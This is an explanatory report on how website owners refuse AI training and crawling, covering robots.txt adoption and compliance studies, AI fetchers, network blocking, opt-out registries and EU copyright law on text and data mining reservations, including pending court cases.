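Longpre and colleagues (2024) examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of the sites behind three AI training corpora. According to a summary of the study in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026), restrictions rose rapidly over 2023 and 2024, and sites restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than other developers'. Lawenda reports that 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of the corpora's domains.

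Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, tracked 40,455 popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024, using robots.txt files saved by Common Crawl. They counted only sites whose robots.txt named an AI crawler and barred it from the whole site. The share of such sites jumped after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, reaching 12% to 14% of the 2,551 largest sites and 8% to 10% of the rest. Growth then slowed, and the share among the largest sites dipped slightly. By October 2024, 484 sites had dropped their restrictions on GPTBot, many of them owned by publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI.

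### Why the rates range from 1% to 60%

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined robots.txt files collected in September 2025 from the million sites that Chrome users visited most. It also checked 3,668 news outlets. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites and found that 9.1% of the misinformation sites disallowed an AI crawler. Mehri and colleagues sampled start-ups that sell software and financial services to businesses. Lawenda crawled ordinary sites in five countries, including many with very few visitors.

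| Study | Sites | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawenda | 3.4 million sites in five countries, October 2026 | Any AI opt-out signal | 0.70% (Germany) to 3.82% (Czech Republic) |
| Mehri and colleagues | 569 start-ups, October 2026 | A rule against at least one training crawler | 3.2% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Top million sites, September 2025 | A whole-site rule against GPTBot | 10.6% |
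| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Top thousand sites, September 2025 | A whole-site rule against GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 3,668 news outlets | A rule against GPTBot | 34.2% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | Reputable news sites that have a robots.txt file | A rule against at least one AI crawler | 60.0% |

These figures are compatible because popular sites opt out much more often than others. In Lawenda's data, sites on a list of the world's most popular opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unlisted sites in the same country. Among the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, the opt-out rate was 31.3%. Popular sites may have more staff to edit the file or more to protect, but the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

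News sites block AI crawlers at especially high rates, but that explains only part of the gap between 34.2% and 60.0%. The higher figure also leaves out sites without a robots.txt file and counts rules against any AI crawler, not just GPTBot.

Start-ups have the opposite incentive because they want people to find their websites. Only 0.5% of those in Mehri and colleagues' sample blocked an AI search crawler. Blocking may also reduce a site's traffic. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) reports that Zhao and Berman's *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found lower traffic at large news publishers that block AI crawlers than at those that don't.

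Opt-outs could change what models learn from, because some kinds of sites block AI crawlers more than others. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting disallowed GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Highly rated outlets supplied 0.46% of the text in a 2020 release of FineWeb and 0.26% in a 2025 release, though the share of text that passed a test of educational quality rose slightly. The comparison does not show that blocking caused the fall.

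Their clearest evidence on withdrawal comes from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's more educational pages. They sampled pages from popular sites and estimated that over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that had blocked Common Crawl from those pages by August 2025, too late to keep the text out of the dataset.

### Delegated consent

To find out who had set each opt-out, Lawenda compared robots.txt files with the templates of vendors that write the file for their customers. Files that matched no template but were identical on several sites went in a separate group, since they probably came from a plugin or a copied list. Vendor defaults produced 15% to 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country.

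Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs come from one company, Shoptet, an e-commerce platform that writes robots.txt for its customers' shops. Archived copies show that a Content Signals line refusing AI training appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between mid-August and mid-September 2026. When Lawenda opened a trial shop in November, the refusal was already selected. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%, close to Germany's.

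When a platform sets the crawler signal for the sites it hosts, the signal is little evidence of what the site owners want. A shopkeeper's site may refuse AI training even though the shopkeeper has never thought about it, and an owner who objects to training may use a platform that writes no refusal.

Vendors can also remove refusals. HasData's *AI Crawler Block Index* identified 165 sites behind Cloudflare that had stopped disallowing GPTBot by 16 September 2026, and attributed the change to Cloudflare replacing one of its managed features. HasData, which sells web-scraping tools, compared files over time and did not run a controlled experiment. If its explanation is right, some owners' stated preferences changed without any action by the owners.

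Few owners opt out when the choice is left to them, even if they want to. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that over 97% wanted a way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of the 38 who knew about it and had their own website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how.

Artists' choice of host also limited how they could refuse crawlers. Liu and colleagues checked 1,182 artists' websites, over 78% of which used one of eight hosting services. Of those services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of the artists using it had done so. Carbonmade disallowed GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers. Squarespace offered a single switch for refusing AI crawlers, and 49 of the 293 artists who used the service (17%) had turned it on. Lawenda found the switch on at only 0.19% of live Squarespace sites.

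### Refusals missing from Common Crawl

Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely includes sites that block CCBot. The lists therefore leave out some of the sites that refuse most clearly.

Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry's public list of all .sk domains. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30% opted out. The rate was 2.94% among sites on the Common Crawl list and 4.78% among sites not on it. Estimates based on the Common Crawl list alone would therefore understate the Slovak opt-out rate by 1.36 percentage points, or about a third.

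The difference comes from sites that block CCBot, which made up 2.75% of the sites missing from the list but 0.35% of those on it. Opt-outs that did not name CCBot were about equally common in both groups.

The Slovak gap may not apply elsewhere, because only that registry publishes its full list, but the error should be in the same direction wherever researchers rely on Common Crawl. Liu and colleagues' history probably undercounts refusals too, since they had to leave out sites that returned an error when CCBot requested robots.txt.

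### Training crawlers mostly obey

To test compliance, Liu and colleagues set up two websites, one with a robots.txt file that disallowed every crawler and one with a file that disallowed AI crawlers by name. From September 2024 to March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited without prompting. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and one of Meta's crawlers. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, downloaded the file and then ignored it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without reading the file.

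This is good evidence that the largest Western developers had built their training crawlers to obey. It is weaker evidence for sites with valuable content, because the test pages held only basic text and images.

Kim and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments on how bots that identify themselves respond to several versions of robots.txt. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, for example when a rule denied access to pages. Bots that collect data for search-engine optimisation complied most, and search engines' crawlers were among the worst, with AI crawlers in between. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read both 2025 studies as finding that the AI crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed robots.txt.

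### Fetchers that answer a live request

Grounding often relies on fetchers, which read a page when a user asks about it. AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these visits. OpenAI says it may not apply because a person asked for the page, and Perplexity takes the same position. According to Google's documentation, its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all its bots respect it, including the one that fetches pages for users.

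OpenAI's position has changed. In November 2024 Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to visit their sites, and ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stayed away. OpenAI removed the promise to comply from its documentation on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, then logged the fetchers that visited their own test sites between September and November 2026:

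| Fetcher | Name it sends | Requests per question (median) | Reads robots.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | Yes |
| xAI | An ordinary web browser | 6 | No |

The test sites allowed every crawler, so no fetcher could break a rule. But a fetcher can't follow robots.txt if its operator never reads the file, and the result for OpenAI matches the company's own statement. A site owner who added a ChatGPT-User rule in 2024, when it worked, may not know that it has probably stopped working.

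Many of the apps in ChatGPT's store use third-party services to read web pages. Liu and colleagues tested 23 of these services, and only one fetched and respected robots.txt. Twenty never requested it.

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports figures for the first half of 2026 from TollBit, a company that sells content licensing. On the European sites TollBit covered, about 15% of the AI page-fetchers it identified reached addresses the sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on more sites than any other bot, partly because more sites disallow it than any other bot of its kind.

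OpenAI's argument has some merit, since a browser doesn't check robots.txt when a person opens a page, and a person could read the recipe and ask ChatGPT about it. But a browser fetches a page for one person, whereas Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reuse a page fetched for one user to answer other users' questions, for between 30 minutes and a day or more. A site that charges for each fetch may be paid once for many answers, and readers may get the old version of a recipe after the blogger has corrected it.

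### What chatbots keep after a refusal

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, tested whether refusing crawlers later keeps a page out of chatbots' answers. They built 20 websites about fictitious people and companies, and gave each visiting crawler its own version of the details. If one crawler read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles, a chatbot that answered "Los Angeles" had got its information through the second crawler.

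After two months the researchers questioned 22 chatbots, and 18 repeated details from the sites. They then took ten sites offline and gave the other ten a rule disallowing all crawlers. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots still gave details from both groups of sites.

This does not show that 12 companies broke the rules, since a chatbot can answer from a copy it already has, and two weeks is a short time for a search index to drop a page. Still, an owner who blocks crawlers or takes a site down may expect the answers to stop, but they mostly continued.

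Duck.ai, the chatbot from the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped repeating the details in both groups and resumed when the sites came back. So a company can quickly withdraw pages from a chatbot's answers if it chooses to.

Ten of the 18 chatbots also relied on search engines, repeating details that the researchers had given only to Google's, Microsoft's or Brave's search crawler. Claude, for instance, repeated details given only to Brave's, so a rule against Anthropic's own crawlers would not have kept them out of its answers. The site's owner would also have had to leave Brave's search results.

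### Why false names distort the counts

A visitor to a website identifies itself in a line called the User-Agent, where it can put any name. If a scraper calls itself GPTBot and breaks a site's rules, the violation will appear in the server's log as OpenAI's. If an AI company's fetcher uses a browser's name, its visit will look like an ordinary reader's. Compliance studies can therefore overcount or undercount violations. Kim and colleagues thought that impostors might explain some apparent violations by bots that usually followed the rules.

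Researchers can check a crawler's name against the IP addresses that its company publishes, but not every company publishes them. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by asking each chatbot about a slightly different web address, so the address identified the fetcher. Seiden and colleagues' false details served the same purpose. Both methods are quick because a chatbot answers within minutes. Tracing a page into a trained model would take much longer, and Seiden and colleagues leave that to future work.

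### Refusing at the network

Instead of relying on a crawler's cooperation, site owners can block its requests on their own server or through a company such as Cloudflare. The blocking software may identify crawlers by their User-Agent name, network address or pattern of requests. A blocked crawler receives an error, a puzzle meant for humans or, in some systems, a page of fake content.

In October 2024, Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites twice, first as an ordinary browser and then under two of Anthropic's crawler names. They concluded that 1,433 sites (14%) blocked the Anthropic names. Only 35 of those sites also listed the names in robots.txt, so a study of robots.txt alone would have missed nearly all of the blocking.

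Blocking has become easier since then. Cloudflare already had a one-click option, and 5.7% of the popular Cloudflare sites in Liu and colleagues' study used it. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has also asked the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers. An owner's answer to that question is better evidence of their wishes than a default setting.

Network-level blocking works poorly in two cases. No crawler uses the name Google-Extended, so a site still has to refuse Google's AI training in robots.txt. A site also can't block a fetcher by name if the fetcher identifies itself as a browser. In a random sample of 100 requests from xAI's fetcher, Chen and colleagues traced only 38 to hosting providers, so blocking the addresses behind the rest might turn away human readers.

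Blocking can also shut out archives and researchers. ArtStation and Carbonmade, two of the sites that host artists' portfolios, challenged all automated requests, which probably keeps many portfolios out of web archives. Liu and colleagues could not test 1,487 of the 10,000 popular sites because those sites rejected their software even when it posed as a browser.

A strict block can even hide the owner's refusal. If a firewall rejects a crawler's request for robots.txt with an error in the 400s, the site counts as having no rules under Koster's standard. Mehri and colleagues had to count seven start-ups as open for this reason, although their firewalls may have been refusing the crawler. A developer who searches Common Crawl's saved robots.txt files for refusals would have the same problem. Owners who block at the network can avoid this by also stating their refusal in robots.txt and letting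 every crawler fetch that file.

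## Opt-out registries

A refusal in robots.txt covers one website, but popular works get copied to many. Suppose an illustrator posts a drawing of a heron on a personal site and refuses AI training there, and ten other sites repost it. A crawler that obeys every robots.txt file will skip the original but may collect all ten copies, because only the operators of those sites can refuse on them.

An opt-out registry is a database where owners list works or sites they want developers to leave out of training. One entry could cover every copy of a work.

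Other techniques tie the refusal to a site, a page or a file. Since March 2026, the IPTC, a standards body for the news media, has recommended thirteen techniques, including robots.txt rules, TDMRep, page tags, firewalls, plain-language rights statements and metadata inside image files. Only the metadata stays with a copied file, and many websites remove it. Publishers rarely combine techniques. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* measures how about 500 publishers refuse AI training. Of the sites that disallowed GPTBot, 86% also disallowed ClaudeBot, but only 4% had a site-wide TDMRep file.

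### Proving who owns the work

The illustrator first has to show that they have the right to opt the heron illustration out. Keller and Posth (2026) point out in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* that European copyright arises automatically, so there is no public record of who owns what. Both worked on CommonsDB, an EU-funded pilot registry of public domain and openly licensed works.

Anyone who adds a record to CommonsDB signs it with a digital certificate tied to a verified identity. The signature proves who made the claim but not that the claim is true, so a stranger with a valid certificate could still register false information about someone else's work.

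### Finding the copies

The registry then needs a way to recognise the picture. Suppose four of the ten sites copied the illustrator's file exactly, five resized it, and one cropped it to the bird's head.

| Identifier | What a match requires | Copies it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | The same address | 1, the original |
| Exact hash, a code computed from the file's bytes | An identical file | 5 |
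| Perceptual fingerprint, a code computed from how the picture looks | A similar picture | 10, and possibly the crop |

One simple kind of fingerprint shrinks the picture to a grey grid, nine cells wide and eight high. A program compares each cell with its right-hand neighbour and writes 1 if the cell is brighter and 0 if it is not. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows make a 64-bit code. Here is one row of the heron before and after resizing:

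| Version | Brightness of the nine cells | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 212, 205, 140, 96, 101, 150, 188, 190, 171 | 11100001 |
| Resized | 210, 206, 143, 95, 99, 152, 186, 191, 170 | 11100001 |

Resizing has slightly changed every brightness value but not which cells are brighter than their neighbours. A heavier edit would flip a few bits, so the program accepts two codes as a match if they differ by no more than a set number of bits. A tight crop moves the bird across the whole grid and can flip too many bits for the codes to match.

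European proposals favour the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard since 2024. It combines a content fingerprint with other codes, including one for comparing meaning. According to Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, the ISCC can be used to identify a work after compression, cropping and minor edits, and owners can compute it in a browser without uploading the work.

Short text is harder to recognise. A text fingerprint typically summarises overlapping runs of words or characters. With runs of five words, an 800-word article has 796 runs, and changing one word in the middle alters five of them, or 0.6%. A 12-word caption has only eight runs, so the same change alters 63% of them. Paraphrase and translation can make this method fail altogether. Fingerprints based on meaning work better in these cases, but they may also match two reporters' separate accounts of the same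 football match. This weakness is serious because writers have the most to gain from a registry, since plain text can't carry embedded metadata.

### Checking billions of items

Each registry record links an identifier to a refusal. An owner who changes their mind edits the record, and the new preference applies to every copy the next time a developer checks the registry.

Storage is a minor problem. A hundred million 64-bit fingerprints take up 800 megabytes, and developers can keep a local copy of the registry instead of querying it for every item. In *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference*, McCarthy (2026) reports that an ordinary Mac mini held and searched all of CommonsDB's 6.5 million records in a demonstration.

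A developer has to download a picture to fingerprint it, so a fingerprint registry can keep the picture out of training but can't prevent the copying or the load on the server. A registry of web addresses avoids this problem. Web crawls typically hold only links to pictures, as Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* notes, so a developer can check the addresses before downloading anything. The European Commission's study of a possible EU registry includes both kinds of check.

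### False matches

A fingerprint check can also match two unrelated pictures. Suppose that a registry lists 10 million pictures and a developer compares them with 12.8 billion images, the size of CommonPool. If the fingerprints were random 64-bit codes, chance alone would produce roughly these numbers of false matches:

| Bits allowed to differ | Expected false matches |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fewer than one |
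| 4 | 4,700 |
| 8 | 36 million |

Real pictures would produce more false matches because many look alike, such as sunsets or product photographs on white backgrounds, although longer codes would help. Even 36 million wrong exclusions would remove only about 0.3% of the developer's dataset. A strict threshold keeps more data but misses more altered copies, so a registry's usefulness depends partly on who sets the threshold. If developers set it, they have a reason to make it strict.

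### False claims

Registries are open to false claims. In 2002 the Internet Archive removed pages at the Church of Scientology's request, although their authors said they had written the pages themselves. A false claim in a registry would have a wider effect, because one entry would exclude every copy of a work. Honest claims can also conflict, for example when an illustrator objects to training on a work but has sold the rights to a publisher that wants to license it.

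The proposed EU registry would not "adjudicate ownership", according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. The study backing the registry discusses ways to handle disputes, but someone would have to run and pay for them. Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, which argues the technology industry's case, objects that metadata attached to individual works is routinely stripped and cannot reliably show who owns them. Fingerprints can identify a work after its metadata has been stripped, but they cannot show who owns it.

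### Spawning's Do Not Train registry

The start-up Spawning ran the best-known registry for artists. Artists could search image datasets on its website, Have I Been Trained, and add their works to its Do Not Train registry. Spawning also proposed ai.txt, a file in which site owners could state their AI preferences.

Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, said in 2022 that it would leave registered works out of the third version. It did not publish that model's training data, so outsiders could not check whether it had done so. Hugging Face used Spawning's data to show developers how many of the links in a dataset had opt-outs, but this did not remove the links.

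The registry and ai.txt are now discontinued. Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, says that Spawning apparently stopped operating in summer 2025. In */ai.txt*, IPTC reports that four of 502 publishers' sites still had the file. Artists who relied on the registry would have to refuse again elsewhere, and some may not know it is gone. Unlike a robots.txt rule, which lasts as long as its site, refusals made through Spawning depended on one small company staying in business.

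In September 2025, Common Crawl published a list of every legal opt-out request it had received from publishers, partly because many users of its data did not know about the requests (Common Crawl, 2025). It has since marked the announcement obsolete.

### OpenAI's Media Manager

On 7 May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their works and specify whether OpenAI could train on them. The tool was meant to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video from many sources. OpenAI promised it by 2025, as Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*.

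OpenAI had still not released its opt-out tool in January 2025. *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (PetaPixel, 2025) reports that the last update came in August 2024, when a spokesperson said the tool was still in development. According to *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025), a former employee told TechCrunch that the tool probably wasn't a priority and that they could not remember anyone working on it.

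OpenAI does not appear to have released Media Manager since. It had a form for requesting exclusion from future training sets, but People Matters reported criticism that the process was cumbersome for images and unavailable for video or audio. The training token that OpenAI backed in October 2026 works through robots.txt, so it can't help the illustrator with the ten reposted copies.

### The proposed EU registry

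The European Commission ordered a study of whether a registry could help copyright owners refuse text and data mining under EU law. The study, published in July 2026, found a registry feasible and proposed testing a central search tool linked to industry or national bodies (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). Bodies such as musicians' royalty collection societies would register works, and the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) would run the central search. Owners could still opt out through robots.txt and other methods.

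The registry does not exist yet. McCarthy reported in September 2026 that the Commission was planning a pilot with the EUIPO. Creative Commons asked for an EU registry and an agreed standard for opt-outs in *Key Issues* (2026), its October response to a Commission consultation on copyright. Keller and Posth want many independent registries that work as one, with the EUIPO setting standards and certifying the registries. They argue that the organisations closest to the works are best placed to verify claims and correct errors.

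The CommonsDB pilot shows that the technology works for millions of records, but it is much weaker evidence that an opt-out registry would work. CommonsDB's records came from five suppliers, including the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam and the National Gallery of Denmark, which know their collections well and have little reason to lie. An opt-out registry would take claims from millions of strangers, some of them with money at stake.

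The publishers' association STM raises a different objection in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, arguing that a registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would not settle whether AI companies comply. That is right, but a registry would make it harder for a developer to claim that it could not find a refusal.

### Why registries suit music better than the web

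The IETF's new vocabulary and robots.txt line do not include a registry. Participants in the workshop that preceded this work broadly agreed that registries were not worth pursuing, at least at first. Nottingham and Krishnan report that participants saw the appeal of using a registry to find a work after it moved or lost its metadata, but several thought registries had proved problematic for anything as large and varied as the internet. The workshop also left out authenticating content owners, which a trustworthy registry would need to do.

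Participants thought registries could work in closed, well-known fields such as commercial music publishing. Record companies already give recordings standard codes (ISRCs) and have a financial reason to keep ownership details accurate. Most web pages have no such code, and many of their authors are anonymous or have forgotten the pages exist.

SoundExchange, which collects royalties for recordings in the US, has tried to build on these codes. PTN's *SoundExchange Launches Global AI Sound-Recording Registry* (2025) describes a registry in which an owner can mark a recording as reserved or ask developers to get in touch. A musician whose recordings already have codes would need to do little more than choose a status, while the heron's illustrator has no existing codes to use.

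### Who should carry the burden

Ed Newton-Rex, founder of Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies for training with permission, argues that opt-out tools put the work on the wrong people. He predicted that most creators would never hear of OpenAI's Media Manager, and that the company would still use it to defend training on their work. Liu and colleagues' survey supports the first prediction, since most of the artists had never heard of robots.txt, a much older tool.

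In December 2024 the British government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners refused, and considered a "do not train" registry as one way to refuse. Respondents complained that opting out would be a heavy burden for individuals and small businesses, and impossible when a work has many copies on many platforms. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the government has shelved the plan.

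A registry could reduce the burden by accepting bulk entries, so that a collecting society could register thousands of members' works at once. But the society would be deciding for its members, much as Shoptet decides for its shopkeepers, and illustrators who belong to no society would still have to register each work themselves. Mondaq's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright Calls for Overhaul* summarises a study for the Parliament that favoured moving to opt-in instead. Opt-in would spare creators the paperwork, but developers could not ask the owners of billions of web pages, so they would have to do without most of those pages.

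### What a registered refusal can reach

A registry can improve on robots.txt because a developer can check it just before training. Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* argues for enforcing owners' choices at that point. Under the IETF's draft rules, by contrast, a copy keeps the preference that applied when the crawler fetched it.

Suppose a crawler fetched an illustrator's picture of a heron in March, the illustrator registered a refusal in June, and training began in September. A developer who checked the registry in August would drop all the copies they recognised, including those fetched before the refusal. If the illustrator registered in October, after training had begun, the refusal could affect only the next model.

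Even a timely registry entry does not oblige the developer to delete the files. The developer could leave the heron out of the training run and keep all eleven copies in its stored crawl. A registry also can't undo earlier scraping. When OpenAI announced Media Manager, a musician complained on X that the offer ignored the works the company had already scraped.

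## When the law gives a refusal force

Outside the European Union, a developer can usually ignore a refusal in robots.txt or a registry without breaking any rule about refusals. Under EU law, an owner who makes a rights reservation, meaning a refusal in the right form, removes the permission that developers would otherwise rely on.

### The EU's mining exception

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including a company, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 4(2) lets the copier keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for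 content online.

When an owner reserves their rights, ordinary copyright law applies again, so a developer needs a licence to copy the work and the owner can sue if there isn't one. A reservation doesn't affect research organisations and cultural institutions that mine works for scientific research, because they have a separate exception that owners can't override.

An owner can also refuse by contract. As Lawenda points out, the directive stops contracts from overriding several of its exceptions, but not the one in Article 4, so a website's terms may exclude mining. In each of the five countries Lawenda studied, however, such opt-outs affected less than 0.1% of sites.

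### The duty to look for reservations

Under copyright law alone, the owner has to discover the copying and sue. Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and complying with reservations of rights. This duty has applied since August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. According to the Act's recitals, it covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place.

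The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Signatories promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable protocols. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused. Lawenda notes that signing does not prove compliance with copyright law, and that reservations made by other appropriate means remain effective. The Commission consulted in December 2025 and January 2026 on which protocols should count, but had not published a list by October.

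The robots.txt promise covers crawlers that a signatory runs or has someone run for it. It does not clearly apply to a developer that downloads Common Crawl's files, because downloading them isn't crawling. The AI Act's duty, however, is not limited to crawling.

### Does a late reservation reach old copies?

Suppose a developer downloads the blogger's soup recipe in March, when the site has no reservation. The blogger adds one in June, and in September the developer trains a model on its stored copies. No court seems to have decided whether that training is lawful.

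One view is that a refusal has no force over copies downloaded before it was made. The developer made its copy lawfully, and Article 4(2) lets it keep the copy for as long as mining requires, without mentioning later objections. Hungary's version of the rule calls for an "advance objection", according to Lawenda, which suggests that the refusal must come before the copying. This view also lets developers plan, since otherwise any of several billion pages might drop out of a dataset before training begins. The IETF's draft rules take the same approach, but they are a technical convention, not an interpretation of the directive.

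The other view is that each use needs its own permission. Article 4(3) lets owners reserve the "use" of a work, and training in September is a use. Training software also makes new copies when it loads the recipe from storage into memory, and the exception no longer covers these by September. Keeping the March copy becomes hard to justify too, because Article 4(2) allows keeping copies only for mining, and the developer may no longer mine the recipe.

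| Developer's act | If the download date decides | If each use needs permission |
|---|---|---|
| March: downloads the recipe | Lawful | Lawful |
| April: trains a first model | Lawful | Lawful |
| June: the blogger reserves the right | | |
| July: keeps the stored copy | Lawful while mining requires it | Probably unlawful |
| September: trains a second model | Lawful | Unlawful |
| October: downloads the recipe again | Unlawful | Unlawful |

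On the first view, a reservation only stops new copies, while on the second it comes close to requiring developers to delete the copies they hold. The first model was lawful on either view.

The second view probably fits the wording of Article 4(3) better, but it is stronger if training involves copying. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, Bonadio (2026) argues that training as such is not reproduction, because it encodes statistical patterns and does not fix the author's expression. If that is right, the September training might need no permission, and the blogger would have to rely on the argument about keeping the copy. Bonadio also argues that if training involves temporary copies, Article 4 permits them unless there is a valid opt-out.

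*Considerations for AI Opt-Out* (Nottingham, 2024) proposed that a site's policy should apply when a developer builds a model, regardless of when the developer obtained the content. Otherwise, Nottingham argued, owners who hadn't known about AI crawlers when their pages were collected would have no recourse. The proposal was for a future standard, with a transition period for existing models.

### What counts as a reservation

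EU countries have written Article 4(3) into national law in different ways. In Germany, a reservation for online works is effective only in machine-readable form. Poland also requires metadata. Slovakia does not require a particular form, although its courts have to read the law in line with the directive. A line reading "no AI training" at the foot of an online recipe might therefore be valid in Slovakia but not in Germany.

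The best-known German case concerns LAION, a non-profit that built a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency's site whose terms prohibited automated access. In September 2024, the Regional Court of Hamburg ruled for LAION under the research exception. The court remarked in passing that a refusal in ordinary language may be machine-readable, which one legal scholar called contrary to the directive's recitals.

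Kneschke lost again in December 2025. According to Mondaq's *Text and data mining for AI training*, the Higher Regional Court held that software must be able to interpret a reservation, not just detect it, and that Kneschke had not shown software could do this in 2021. The court did not permanently rule out reservations in ordinary language. Lawenda reports that it called the question disputed and the requirement open to any technology. A sentence that failed as a reservation in 2021 might therefore bind a crawler's operator today, and a company that sells language models would struggle to argue that its software can't understand "do not use for AI training".

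The appeal court also attributed the stock agency's reservation to Kneschke, treating the agency as a licensee acting within its contract. Platforms may not always be able to reserve rights on an owner's behalf. It is still unsettled whether a default setting counts as the owner's decision. If courts decide that it doesn't, most Czech refusals would have no legal force, because they come from one platform's default.

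Kneschke appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026. The court is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

DPG Media and other publishers in the Netherlands sued HowardsHome, a news monitoring service. In October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court accepted HowardsHome's mining defence because the publishers had not properly reserved their rights, as Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training* explains. Their refusal was too narrow because their robots.txt files excluded only certain AI crawlers.

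This reasoning could undermine many existing opt-outs. Among sites that refuse through crawler rules, Lawenda found that between 20% (Poland) and 42% (Slovakia) name the crawlers of only one company. Such a file may not reserve rights against any other company. TDMRep, Content Signals and the new shared token avoid this problem by stating the refused use. However, the token covers only generative AI training, so it would not help a publisher against a monitoring service.

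An appeal court in Budapest has also accepted robots.txt as a way for owners to object in machine-readable form. Its ruling, from December 2024, concerned search indexing.

### Like Company v. Google

The first generative AI case at the EU's Court of Justice could settle some of these questions for every member state. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news portals, says that Google trained Gemini's models on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the answers.

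On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the EU not to answer the training questions. He reasoned that nothing showed Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the EU's special right for press publishers covers. For completeness, he added that the mining exception generally permits training, according to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

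*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes Szpunar's two limits on this permission. Developers must have lawful access, so they can't train on pirate sites or get around technical protection. They must also respect reservations. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a way to make one and specifically mentions Google-Extended. Even a website's terms may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. This is close to the Hamburg appeal court's position but more helpful to owners, because it depends on what today's crawlers can do, not those of 2021.

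*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) is not binding, though the Court often follows such advice. It also describes some of its views on the hypothetical questions as provisional. The judges are now deliberating, with no date for a judgment. If they accept the recommendation in full, they will not answer the training questions, and national courts will have only Szpunar's comments as guidance.

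Szpunar was also asked, in effect, how owners would know whether a developer had respected their refusal, and pointed to the training data summary that the AI Act requires. The summary helps large publishers more than small ones. Under the Commission's template, most providers have to list only the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content, so a recipe blog would probably not appear.

In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) criticizes the opinion on competition-law grounds and asks whether publishers can effectively refuse. Schrepel counts 34 market assumptions in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced. The central one is that publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found to be true.

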